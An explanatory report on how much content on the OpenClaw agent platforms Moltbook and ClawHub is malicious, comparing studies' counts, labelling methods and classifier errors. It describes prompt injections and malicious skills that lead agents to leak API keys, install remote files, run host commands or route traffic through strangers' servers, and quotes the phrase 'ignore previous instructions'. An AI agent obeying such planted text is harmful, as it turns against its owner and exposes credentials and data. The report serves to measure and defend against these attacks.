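# How much activity on open AI agent platforms is malicious, and what that share says about safety

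## What is counted, and how hostile content reaches an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Software around the model gives it tools (commands for searching the web, editing a file or sending a message), a memory that lasts from one session to the next, and accounts with the passwords and keys that open them. The model receives the task as text and picks an action, the software performs it and returns the result as text, and the model picks the next action. The deployer is the company or person who runs the agent and grants its permissions. Because an agent can act, misreading a web page can lead it to forward somebody's email, whereas a chatbot that misreads the page gives its user a bad answer.

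Much of the research on hostile content concerns OpenClaw, a free AI agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. He renamed it twice in January 2026, so it appears in older accounts as Clawdbot or Moltbot. According to OpenClaw's documentation, people run the agent on their own machines and talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can summarise an inbox, fill in web forms and run jobs on a schedule, and users choose which company's language model it runs on. A non-profit foundation now looks after the project.

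An open platform is a site where almost anyone's agent can post content, or read or install what strangers have uploaded. Two such platforms have developed around OpenClaw.

Moltbook is a discussion forum for agents, launched by Matt Schlicht on 28 January 2026. Its layout is much like Reddit's. Agents post, comment and vote in topic boards, and humans officially only watch. Meta agreed to buy it that March, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), wrote that an agent joins when its owner sends it a link to a file of instructions. The agent saves the file, registers an account, and schedules a recurring task to return to the site every four hours, fetch another file of instructions and follow it. By October the site's documentation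 recommended a visit every 30 minutes, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Moltbook* (2026). An agent on Moltbook therefore reads strangers' posts routinely, without anyone deciding each time that it should.

ClawHub is a registry, a public catalogue from which agents or their owners install add-ons. Most of these add-ons are skills. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* defines a skill as a bundle of text built around one instruction file, which can also contain scripts (small programs). The text gives the agent instructions for a task, such as reading a calendar or tracking a share price. Anyone can publish a skill if their account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, is old enough; in February 2026 a week was enough. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page now also describes automated checks on each release, user reports, and moderators who can hide a listing or ban an account.

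Researchers and security firms have tried to measure how much of the content on open agent platforms is hostile. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs classed 18.28% of the Moltbook posts it collected as harmful, which leaves more than 80% benign. To judge whether that is good news, a reader also needs to know how a hostile post causes damage and what was counted in the percentage.

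### Two ways in

Hostile content reaches an agent mainly because the agent reads it or because somebody installs it.

An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone places in content an agent will read, to make the agent serve the writer instead of its user. In a direct prompt injection, a user types the manipulative text into the model. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* credits the distinction to NIST, the US standards agency. The indirect attack works because a language model takes in everything as text, including the deployer's request, a note from the agent's memory and a forum post the agent has just fetched. The model has to work out from markings, wording and context which parts are instructions to follow. In January 2026, Willison thought the latest models had become better at spotting and refusing malicious instructions but were still very far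 from guaranteed safety.

In an invented example, a bookkeeper's agent checks Moltbook between jobs and opens a post headed "Fix for the calendar sync bug". The post lists four sensible steps and a fifth, which is to paste the agent's settings file into a reply so that others can confirm the version. That file holds the key to the bookkeeper's email. If the agent follows all five steps, it posts the key on a public forum within seconds, without the bookkeeper seeing any of this happen.

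A malicious skill reaches an agent by being installed. In another invented example, a florist's agent installs "invoice-sorter" from a registry. The skill does sort invoices, but its instructions begin with a setup command that downloads a "helper", which copies every password saved in the florist's browser. The agent has more reason to trust these instructions than a stranger's forum post, because its owner wanted the skill.

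The florist's case resembles real ones. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) covers an audit by Koi Security in which most of the malicious skills had a professional-looking page with a false "Prerequisites" section. On a Mac, the instructions were to copy a script from a website and paste it into the Terminal, the window for typing commands to the computer. The script then downloaded a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency keys. Here the attacker fools the human, so the attack can succeed even if the agent makes no mistake. Other skills in the audit hid a back door in otherwise working code or sent the agent's credentials to an outside address.

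### From a hostile item to a loss

Between the hostile text and the damage lie four stages:

1. A hostile item exists. Somebody has published the post or uploaded the skill.
2. An agent reads it. This is exposure.
3. The agent does what the item's author wanted. The compliance rate is the proportion of exposures after which this happens.
4. Somebody suffers a loss: money, credentials, private data, control of a computer.

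The chain can break at any point. A post may sink unread, or an agent may read it and carry on with its work. An agent may even comply and have nothing to give away. Willison's name for the dangerous combination is the "lethal trifecta", which Nolan explains in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026): access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Every agent on Moltbook has at least the second, and posting there already supplies a good part of the third. What varies from one deployer to another is mostly how much private data the agent can reach. (Losses can also come about with no hostile item involved, for instance when a platform leaves its own database open.)

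Most of the published percentages describe the first stage. 10a Labs counted posts, and Koi Security counted skills, finding 341 malicious ones out of 2,857. Neither figure reflects how many agents read a given post or installed a given skill. 10a Labs describes its work as documenting an "exposure surface" and did not try to measure what agents did afterwards.

Download figures come closer to measuring exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills in one wave of attacks, and that those of a single publisher had almost 7,000 downloads. By August 2026, one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Downloads are still an imperfect measure of exposure,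 because one machine can fetch the same file many times and some copies go to scanners and researchers. Download counts can also be manipulated. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly artificially inflated the popularity of a demonstration skill that contained a back door but was meant to be harmless, and many real users then downloaded it.

For a forum, the natural measure of exposure would be view-weighted prevalence, the proportion of views that go to harmful content. Unlike the proportion of posts that are harmful, it gives more weight to a scam that ten thousand agents open than to a scam that one agent opens.

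Compliance rates come mainly from experiments in which researchers plant hostile text where an agent will find it and record what the agent does. Figures for the last stage come from incident reports, which tend to give the number of victims or stolen keys but not a rate, because nobody knows how many agents encountered the same attack and were unharmed.

### A share of what?

A base rate is the proportion of items or events in a defined population that are of a given kind. The population is the denominator, and on these platforms it could be posts, comments, skills, accounts, visits or sessions.

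Moltbook's accounts show how much the choice of what to count can change the result. On 1 October 2026 the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which, Exame noted, only 214,000 had a verified link to a human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. A thousand hostile accounts would make up 0.03% of the registered agents but about 0.5% of the active ones, a share more than fifteen times as large for the same danger. Counting people would change the share again. When the forum was new and advertised 1.5 million agents, the security firm Wiz traced them to just 17,000 humans.

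Using posts as the denominator has a different weakness, because a few accounts write so many of them. In Exame's sample from June to September, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts, and one of them wrote 1,251 of the 12,225. If that account's operator had posted scams instead, the malicious share of the sample would have risen by about ten percentage points.

The malicious share can also fall just because the registry grows. The 341 malicious skills Koi found were 12% of those it audited in February. ClawHub's undated marketing listing on Product Hunt advertises more than 52,700 tools. If the registry had grown to that size with the same 341 still in it and no new malicious ones, the share would have fallen to 0.6%, but the harm to anyone who installed one of the 341 would have been the same.

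The numerator needs the same care, since "harmful" has no fixed meaning. The posts that 10a Labs counts as harmful include insults and high-pressure rhetoric as well as attempts to steal credentials. Insulting an agent is unpleasant, but it doesn't give anyone access to a bank account, so it helps to separate two terms. The harmful share is the proportion of items that somebody has labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious share covers only attempts at theft, fraud, unauthorised commands or similar technical abuse, and is always smaller. When a headline reports the harmful share, readers will often mistake it for the malicious share.

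### Labels from a language model

Several hundred thousand posts are too many to read by hand, so researchers commonly have a language model label them. They write a prompt that defines each category, add one post, and have the model return a label; a script repeats this for every post. People then check a sample and rewrite the prompt where the labels look wrong. Registries use the same technique on skills. Since February 2026, ClawHub has scanned every new skill with a tool from the security service VirusTotal that relies on Google's Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub publishes the skills that the scanner labels harmless, adds a warning to those it labels suspicious, and blocks those it labels malicious.

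A classifier of this kind can flag a benign item as harmful (a false positive) or pass a hostile item as benign (a missed case). Agent forums are prone to false positives because a post warning others about a password-stealing skill uses much the same vocabulary as the skill, and security is a popular subject on Moltbook. On missed cases, The Decoder points out that many of the malicious skills looked harmless themselves but directed the agent to fetch something harmful from elsewhere, and that the scanner cannot catch targeted prompt injections written in ordinary language.

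Some items are hard to classify even for a careful human. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner both marked *Moltbook*, a ClawHub skill for using Moltbook, as suspicious, partly because it has agents fetch remote files and follow whatever is in them, so the operator could change an agent's behaviour later. Willison described this mechanism as the forum's normal way of working. The label looks like a false positive if it is meant to identify thieves, but it seems right as a warning about risky design. VirusTotal rated a similar Moltbook client, Кошкин's *AyliFox Agent*, as benign, while OpenClaw's scanner rated it as suspicious.

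The effect of these errors on a published share is easy to work out. Let *p* be the true malicious share, *s* the proportion of malicious items that the classifier catches, and *f* the proportion of benign items that it wrongly flags. The share it reports, *r*, is then

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If 100 of 10,000 posts are malicious, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 malicious posts and 198 benign ones. The reported share is then 2.9%, nearly three times the true 1%, and about two in three flagged posts are benign. False positives make up a larger share of flagged posts as malicious posts become rarer. On a forum with no malicious posts, the same classifier would still flag 2% of posts.

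A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true share with *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), which gives 1% in the example. Checking a few hundred posts by hand often gives only a rough estimate of either rate. The estimate of *s* is especially poor when malicious posts are rare, because a small sample of the posts classified as benign may contain no missed cases. Alternatively, experts can review every flagged post. In the example, they would remove the 198 innocent posts and leave 90, a share of 0.9%. That is slightly too low because the reviewers would not see the ten malicious posts the classifier missed.

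## 10a Labs' count of Moltbook posts: 18% harmful, 1.5% malicious

10a Labs is an American company that tests AI systems for safety and tracks how people misuse them. For the paper *When Agents Talk*, its researchers collected 228,684 Moltbook posts made by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026.

10a Labs left out comments, although agents read those too. Moltbook was reporting 12 million comments by mid-February, according to Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. The dataset also covers only seventeen early days, which hold less than 6% of the more than 4 million posts that Garcia and colleagues later analysed. It also seems to exclude posts that Moltbook had deleted. Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts by 16 February, most of them cryptocurrency spam from the 7th to the 9th. Their daily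 figures imply that roughly 229,000 posts from before 14 February survived, almost exactly the number 10a Labs collected.

10a Labs sorted the nearly 5,000 posts with the most engagement into 98 topics using semantic clustering, which turns each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and groups posts with similar numbers. The largest topic was how agents keep a long-term memory (294 posts), followed by karma, the score an account earns from votes (198), and whether code from strangers can be trusted (113). Ethics took up about 270 posts across several topics, and cryptocurrency and trading more than 180. 10a Labs often found harmful posts inside ordinary discussions about running an agent, so an owner could not avoid them just by keeping an agent to the practical boards.

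### How 10a Labs labelled the posts

A language model labelled the posts in two passes. It first separated benign posts from the rest, then labelled each remaining post toxic, manipulative or malicious. A post that fitted several labels got only the most severe one, so an insulting post that also asked for a password counts once, as malicious.

10a Labs' definitions match those in *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) almost word for word, but 10a Labs dropped the "edgy" level, which covered irony and mild provocation. Without it, 10a Labs has to label a boastful or sarcastic post either benign or harmful.

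| Label | What it covers | Share | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 81.72% | about 186,900 |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech, demeaning language | 3.7% | about 8,500 |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, love-bombing (showering someone with affection to win influence), anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 12.88% | about 29,500 |
| Malicious | Scams, leaks of private data, instructions for abuse, other explicit ill intent or illegal acts | 1.48% | 3,378 |
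| Unlabelled | No label assigned | 0.22% | about 500 |

The headline figure of 18.28% counts every post not labelled benign, including posts with no label. Without the unlabelled posts, it falls only slightly, to 18.06%. About 70% of the posts in the headline figure are manipulative, 20% are toxic and 8% are malicious. Malicious posts therefore make up about one in 68 of all posts, and reading "18% harmful" as the share that attack agents would overstate that share by a factor of twelve.

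10a Labs concedes that the manipulative label may have been applied to too many posts. That is easy to believe, because agents on this forum were founding mock kingdoms and religions and writing manifestos, all of which use the language of fear and obedience. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their own manipulative level with an invitation to join the "Church of MEOWL", which promises that token holders will be spared "when Skynet rises". Such a post could be coercion, a joke or an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and the model had to classify thousands of similarly ambiguous posts. If half of the manipulative posts were really benign, the harmful share would drop from 18.3% to 11.8%, and the malicious share would not change.

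To check the model's labels, reviewers read about 400 posts by hand, and experts reviewed the posts it had flagged as malicious. A random sample of 400 would contain around 50 manipulative posts, enough to notice if the model applied that label too often, but only about six malicious ones, far too few to estimate how many it missed. The expert review couldn't find missed posts either, because it covered only flagged ones. 10a Labs doesn't report how often its reviewers agreed with the model or with each other, so nobody outside the firm can calculate a corrected share. The malicious share still deserves more trust than the harmful share, because experts reviewed the posts counted in it and its definition depends less on tone.

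### What the malicious posts asked for

Many malicious posts tried to obtain credentials, usually API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a paid service. Some simply asked for them, such as a post titled "My human shares API keys all the time?!" that invited other agents to share theirs. Another post ordered agents to cast three upvotes at once. 10a Labs classified it as credential theft too, because the command would have used each agent's own key.

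Other posts offered a new skill or configuration file. One author said a new "master skill" needed testers and gave a command that would download a file from an outside server into the agent's skills folder. Agents read that folder again in later sessions, so the author could keep influencing an agent long after the post had disappeared from view.

Some posts were meant to get agents to run a command on the host, the computer the agent works on. The pretext was often friendly. One was an invitation to join in building a "hospital gateway" by running a single command. Another was a three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov". 10a Labs describes the software behind that guide as complex malware that adds the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and steals API keys.

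A less obvious danger came from offers of free or cheap access to language models. One post advertised Claude Opus 4.5, an expensive model from Anthropic, as a gift to all AI agents. To accept, an agent had to send its requests through a stranger's server. The owner of such a server may be able to read everything the agent sends to the model, including its user's documents, and can also change the answers on their way back. The agent would still seem to be working normally.

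The last type of post that 10a Labs describes tried to make agents upvote, follow or repost by using fake system notices or direct orders. This does little damage to an agent's owner, but a thief would use the same method to steal a key.

10a Labs ran its clustering on the malicious posts too. It sorted 2,626 of them into 74 groups and left 752 outside any group. These were the ten largest:

| Cluster, as 10a Labs named it | Posts | Accounts | Average comments |
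|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading signal scam | 207 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Civilizational collapse prediction misinformation | 181 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Cryptocurrency scam links | 112 | 112 | 2.9 |
| AI service scams | 107 | 76 | 10.6 |
| API key theft testing | 100 | 85 | 18.7 |
| Cryptocurrency begging and scams | 93 | 58 | 27.0 |
| Bot spam and vote manipulation | 89 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Cryptocurrency wallet phishing scam | 68 | 62 | 0.9 |
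| IP address harvesting scam | 63 | 37 | 63.5 |
| Identity verification phishing scam | 61 | 59 | 2.8 |

Much of the malicious content is fraud of a kind that predates agent platforms. About 800 malicious posts, nearly a quarter of the total, are in clusters about cryptocurrency, wallets or trading. The cluster that 10a Labs named "Prompt Injection Attack" has only 23 posts, although several clusters with other names also contain hostile instructions.

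Some clusters on the list are not technical attacks. Predictions that civilisation is about to collapse may be false and unpleasant, but reading one doesn't make an agent leak its keys or run commands. The same is true of a cluster of 33 posts about psychedelics and dubious consciousness products, unless an agent can buy them. Other clusters have ambiguous names, such as "SSRF Vulnerability Research Exploitation" (52 posts). SSRF is a way of tricking a server into fetching addresses that it should keep private, and both security researchers and criminals write about it. None of these clusters is big enough to change the malicious share much. Without the collapse predictions, it falls from 1.48% to 1.40%.

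The number of accounts varies more from cluster to cluster than the number of posts. At most four accounts wrote the 388 posts in the two largest clusters. Of the 74 clusters, 24 came from three or fewer accounts each, and those 24 contain 922 posts, more than a quarter of all the malicious posts. A moderator could have removed many of the malicious posts by banning a few dozen accounts. The cryptocurrency scam links, by contrast, appeared in 112 posts from 112 accounts and got almost no upvotes. They could have come from one person with many throwaway accounts or from many separate scammers, and the counts don't show which. Banning accounts one at a time would do little in either case.

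### The two spam campaigns of 31 January

Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts in one day. 10a Labs treats the posts as two campaigns but thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts.

The larger campaign, of 5,295 posts, repeated a slogan that began "Karma for Karma" and ended "No more humans". A single copy appeared at 04:24 UTC, apparently as a test. At 15:49 thehackerman published 199 copies within a minute. At 16:06 Hackerclaw published 4,999 more in one minute. The final 96, with a lobster emoji added, appeared between 20:51 and 20:53.

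The other campaign began less than half an hour after the flood. Its 1,884 posts used the greeting "Hello all! happy to be here" and carried a prompt injection, text made to look like hidden system instructions, with fake commands for upvoting and following. The accounts published 1,019 posts at 16:33 and 16:34, then 450 between 17:07 and 17:21. Three smaller bursts of 135, 123 and 157 posts followed, the last ending at 20:08. In the hour from 16:00, when the main flood and the first greetings went up, two-thirds of new posts on the forum were harmful by Jiang and colleagues' count.

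Posting 5,000 times in a minute is too fast for an agent to think about each post. A person can write a script that publishes through an agent's account, and Moltbook did not yet have the verification test for agents that it introduced in early February. 10a Labs also points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a harmful post need not reflect any intention of the agent's own. The 18.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often language models become hostile without being told to.

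The effect of the campaigns on the headline figure is simple to estimate. A share of 18.28% of 228,684 posts is about 41,800 harmful posts. 10a Labs describes the campaign posts as containing overt hostility, manipulative rhetoric or deceptive engagement tactics, which makes it likely that the model labelled nearly all of them harmful. If it labelled every one harmful, taking them out of both the harmful posts and the total gives

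(41,803 − 7,179) / (228,684 − 7,179) = 34,624 / 221,505 ≈ 15.6%

Two accounts, probably run by one person, raised the harmful share of a seventeen-day dataset by up to 2.7 percentage points, nearly all of it in about five hours. They posted up to one in six of the harmful posts. The remaining 15.6% still consists mainly of posts labeled manipulative.

10a Labs includes prompt injections in its malicious class, yet most of the greeting campaign's 1,884 injections don't seem to be there. Nearly identical posts should fall into the same cluster, and the only malicious cluster that resembles the campaign contains 89 posts of bot spam and vote manipulation. Adding all 752 unclustered malicious posts would still account for fewer than half of the injections. The rest were probably labelled manipulative. That label is defensible if it is meant to reflect the size of the loss, since the author wanted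 only votes and followers, but harder to defend if it is meant to reflect the method, because the posts gave agents unauthorised commands under a false identity. Counting the whole campaign as malicious would raise the malicious share to as much as 2.3%.

### How the firm presented the result

10a Labs announced its study on 4 June in Business Wire's *10a Labs Study Maps Agent Behavior on Moltbook* (2026), nearly four months after the last post in the dataset. The firm's chief executive, Bobby McKenzie, said in the announcement that over 80% of activity on Moltbook was benign but that "a meaningful subset is malicious", and that agents were likely to come across this malicious activity during routine activity.

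That is a fair summary of the study if "activity" means posts. One post in 68 was malicious, so an agent that returns every few hours and reads widely will probably come across one before long, though how soon depends on which posts it opens.

The announcement's first key finding, that roughly 18% of the posts agents "encountered during normal platform use" were toxic, manipulative or malicious, goes further than the data. The researchers counted published posts, and the share among posts agents read would be the same only if agents opened harmful posts as often as benign ones. Comment counts, a rough measure of attention, suggest that they may not have. Posts in the 74 malicious clusters drew about 16 comments on average, while Chen and colleagues found an average of 31.7 for posts from the forum's first eleven days, which make up most of the dataset. The 23 posts in the prompt injection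 cluster were exceptions, averaging 112 comments each. Also, few agents can have read more than a handful of the 4,999 identical slogans that appeared at 16:06.

10a Labs sells classification systems, threat intelligence and red teaming (attacking a client's AI system to find its weaknesses), and customers have more reason to buy these services if agent platforms look dangerous. But its published tables contain most of what a sceptic needs to check its analysis, including the number of accounts behind each malicious cluster and the minute-by-minute record of the spam.

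The researchers are also more cautious in the study than the firm was in its announcement. They claim only to have documented an exposure surface, not any compromise. They leave to later research how hostile instructions spread between agents and under what conditions they lead to a break-in.

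## Other counts of the same forum, and why they disagree

Other researchers counted content on Moltbook over roughly the same weeks as 10a Labs and published percentages ranging from 1.4% to 28.7%. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things.

### What each study counted

Jiang and colleagues collected 44,411 posts, all they could retrieve from the forum's opening to the end of 31 January. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model rated 44,376 of them on a five-level scale: 73.01% safe, 8.41% edgy, 10.44% toxic, 6.71% manipulative and 1.43% malicious. The three most severe levels total 18.58%. Jiang and colleagues also write that more than a quarter of posts carry measurable risk, but that figure includes edgy posts, such as one in which an agent from Brazil says it is "here to dominate".

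Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used a word list instead of a language model. They searched 39,026 posts for words that prompt a reader to act, such as "use", "run", "should" and "how to". They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it had at least one match, and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. The method isn't designed to detect harmful intent. It would count instructions for backing up a calendar and advice that you should never share your keys, but it might miss a scam worded as "free tokens here".

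*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 28.7%, in a study of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. This is the proportion of posts that touch on safety in a very broad sense, including consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, so a post recommending stronger passwords would count. Zhang and colleagues also ran a narrower detector, which looked for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack and found 15,915 instances. They report this as about 4% of all content, though dividing by the total number of posts and comments gives 3.3%.

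In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) labelled 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments collected up to 9 March, by far the most material of any count. They put 27.6% of these items in the top three levels of Jiang and colleagues' scale. Comments make up 84% of the items, so the result mostly describes comments, which both 10a Labs and Jiang and colleagues left out. Comments normally far outnumber posts on the forum. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), another public dataset, has 2.2 million comments and 232,000 posts.

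| Study | Items | Period (2026) | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | 28 January to 13 February | Language model | 18.28% not benign; 1.48% malicious |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts | 27 to 31 January | Language model | 18.58% toxic or worse; 1.43% malicious |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Snapshot, date not given | Word list | 18.4% contain action-inducing language |
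| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | 28 January to 5 February | Keywords and text patterns | 28.7% of posts touch safety themes; 3.3% of content matches an attack pattern |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts, 2,100,589 comments | 27 January to 9 March | Similarity to already labelled posts | 27.6% toxic or worse; 7.2% malicious |

### Three figures near 18%

Three of these studies report almost the same number, but that doesn't make 18% well established. Manik and Wang's figure measures the use of instructive language, not harm. The other two studies measure harm on nearly the same scale, but they found different mixes of it. Jiang and colleagues counted more toxic posts than manipulative ones, whereas 10a Labs counted more than three times as many manipulative posts as toxic ones.

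The totals agree largely because of the spam flood of 31 January. In the hour from 16:00 UTC, about 7,490 posts went up and GPT-5.2 labelled 4,995 of them harmful, a peak of 66.71%. Jiang and colleagues found a cluster of 4,535 near-identical posts by Hackerclaw, one of the two accounts in 10a Labs' spam campaigns. They don't give the hour of these posts, but according to 10a Labs' timings, nearly all of them went up during the peak hour.

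Working out the harmful share without the flood requires an assumption about how the model labelled it, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. If it labelled every flood post harmful, the calculation is

(8,244 − 4,535) / (44,376 − 4,535) = 3,709 / 39,841 ≈ 9.3%

The model may have labelled some copies harmless. But the number of toxic posts rose from 35 in the previous hour to 3,987, so most of them probably came from the flood. If about 3,950 flood posts were labelled harmful, the share without the flood is 10.8%. Leaving out the whole hour gives 8.8%. That method doesn't require an estimate of how many flood posts were labelled harmful, but it also discards some ordinary posts.

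The flood accounts for nearly half of the harmful share in Jiang and colleagues' data. In 10a Labs' dataset, which is five times as large, removing both spam campaigns lowers the share only to about 15.6%. The two studies' harmful shares agree when the flood is included but differ by around five percentage points or more when it is removed.

Some of that remaining difference probably arises because 10a Labs had no edgy level. If GPT-5.2 had been required to sort the posts it labelled edgy into benign and harmful, and had called two-thirds of them harmful, the harmful share without the flood would also have been about 15.6%. The forum may also have become nastier in February. The published totals aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

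### How far the labels can be trusted

Before using GPT-5.2, two researchers on Jiang and colleagues' team labelled a random sample of 381 posts by hand. They began with 100 posts, working independently, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the fact that two people will often agree by luck, especially when most posts belong to one class. If *a* is the proportion of posts on which they agree and *c* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

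κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers' first toxicity ratings had a kappa of 0.44, which is usually considered moderate. If they used the five levels about as often as those levels occur in the full dataset, they would agree on 56% of posts by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on about 75%.

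The labellers discussed the posts they had disagreed about, refined the definitions and labelled the same 100 posts again, this time scoring 0.75 for agreement. On the remaining 281 posts they scored 0.71, agreeing on about 87 in 100. The 0.71 is the better guide to how clear the definitions are, because they had not yet discussed those posts. They agreed more readily on a post's topic, scoring 0.82 from the start. Although they study AI for a living, they needed a written code and a round of discussion to agree on whether a post was harmful.

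GPT-5.2 then labelled the same 381 posts and matched the researchers' final labels on 350 of them (91.86%). Jiang and colleagues don't break this down by level or report separate figures for topic and toxicity. A program that called every post safe would have scored about 73% on toxicity, so the model clearly did much better. This accuracy is reasonable support for the broad split between safe and unsafe posts.

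The hand-labelled sample is much weaker evidence about the malicious class, for the same reason as 10a Labs' hand check. It should contain only about five malicious posts, so a model that missed all five could still score above 98%. Across the full dataset, an error rate of 8% would mean about 3,600 wrong labels, nearly six times the 633 posts labelled malicious. If the model catches 90% of malicious posts and never flags an innocent one, correcting the reported share gives a true share of 1.6%. If it catches 90% but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts, the true share is 0.5%. In the hand-labelled sample, those two cases would differ by about four posts.

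The flood also tests the model's consistency, because the model labelled the same slogan thousands of times. By 10a Labs' timings, at least 4,400 of the 4,535 near-identical posts went up in the peak hour. The model labelled 3,987 of that hour's posts toxic and 975 manipulative. Neither class is large enough to include all the copies, so the model must have given at least several hundred of them a different label from the rest. It was even less consistent about their topic, since the largest topic that hour, socialising, had only 3,157 posts.

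### The malicious share: 1.5%, or 7%?

The malicious shares in Jiang and colleagues' and 10a Labs' data, 1.43% and 1.48%, deserve more attention than the two totals near 18%, because both studies define malicious the same way and the flood barely affects that share. In the hour with the highest harmful share, GPT-5.2 labelled only 33 posts malicious, less than half a percent of that hour's posts, so there was little theft or fraud. Excluding that hour raises the malicious share slightly, to 1.6%.

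The two results aren't fully independent, since Jiang and colleagues' posts probably make up about a fifth of 10a Labs' dataset. If 10a Labs' model labelled those posts the same way, it also labelled 1.49% of the other posts malicious, which suggests a fairly steady rate into mid-February. But the results could also agree because two language models working from the same definition made the same mistakes.

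Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same five levels and found almost five times as much, 179,136 malicious items or 7.2%. They labeled items using the same kind of numerical representation as 10a Labs' clustering, rather than asking a language model to judge each one. A program found 20 typical points for each label among Jiang and colleagues' posts, and each new post or comment took the label of the nearest point.

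This method needs little enough computation to run on millions of items, but it handles rare classes poorly. The malicious label got 20 points on the map from 633 posts, the same number as the safe label got from 32,399. The method ignores how rare malicious posts are, so an ordinary post about trading tokens can end up closest to a scam. This appears to have happened often. Zerhoudi and colleagues labeled 48.46% of economic discussions malicious, compared with 6.34% in Jiang and colleagues' data. They labeled 39.2% of the forum as a whole safe, compared with 73.01% in Jiang and colleagues' data.

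GPT-5.2's errors also carry over into the results. *Form Without Function* describes all 44,376 starting posts as annotated by two human experts, but people had labelled only the 381. Multiplying each topic's malicious share by its number of items gives about 241,000 malicious items, a third more than the study's total, so either the two tables cover different items or one of them is wrong.

Even so, some of the increase may be real. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data include comments and extend into March, and cryptocurrency posts were increasing again by then. They made up 15.1% of posts on the main board in the week before 25 February and 53.1% in the week after. For posts in the first seventeen days, 1.5% is the better supported figure. Nobody has published a comparably careful figure for comments.

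Counts of prompt injection alone vary even more. Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, covered 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January in *Risk Assessment Report*, one of the earliest surveys of the forum. Simula also maintains the public archive that Zhang and colleagues used, as did Manik and Wang. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites Simula's finding that 2.6% of content contained prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues' attack detector, run on the archive up to 5 February, classed 3.7% of its 15,915 matches as prompt injection, or about 0.12% of content. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", or 1.1%.

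These figures differ by a factor of about twenty, and the different dates can explain only part of that. The label "prompt injection" is also used loosely. Zhang and colleagues' main example is a post that reported a bug in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it. That is a danger to the forum, but prompt injection usually means sneaking instructions into an agent, which the post doesn't do.

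The breakdown by topic is more useful to an owner. In Jiang and colleagues' data, economic posts are 9% of the total but account for about 40% of the malicious ones, so an agent that reads the forum for trading tips will see malicious posts at more than four times the average rate. Only 39.74% of political posts are safe, the lowest share of any topic, though this is mostly because of insults.

### Changes over time, and a few prolific accounts

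Attacks were most common at the start. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged about 20% of content on the second day, but the rate quickly settled near 4%. A count that ended in January would therefore have found a different share from one that ran into February, even if both used the same method.

Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the number of posts in an hour and the share that were harmful. They suggest that agents in a crowd may get carried away, much as people do. Moltbook's growth may also explain the correlation. Posts and abuse both increased as the site became famous, so the quiet hours were mostly the early ones, before spammers had arrived. The hours with ten posts or fewer were almost free of harmful content, but an hour with so few posts would usually contain none even at a rate of several percent. The busiest hour was busy because one account posted thousands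 of slogans, not because a crowd of agents was active.

A few accounts can also produce a large share of the harmful items in a much longer count. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute 141,258 harmful items, 20.5% of all they found, to ten of 30,528 authors. The most prolific of the ten mostly repeated near-identical text. Other agents gave the ten 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, so an agent can't rely on a post's score as a warning.

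Banning all ten authors would have lowered the harmful share from 27.6% to 24.7%. Their harmful items, and the harmful proportion of each author's output, imply that they wrote about 276,000 items in all, including benign ones. Either thousands of accounts posted harmful content, or Zerhoudi and colleagues' method mislabelled harmless content from thousands of accounts.

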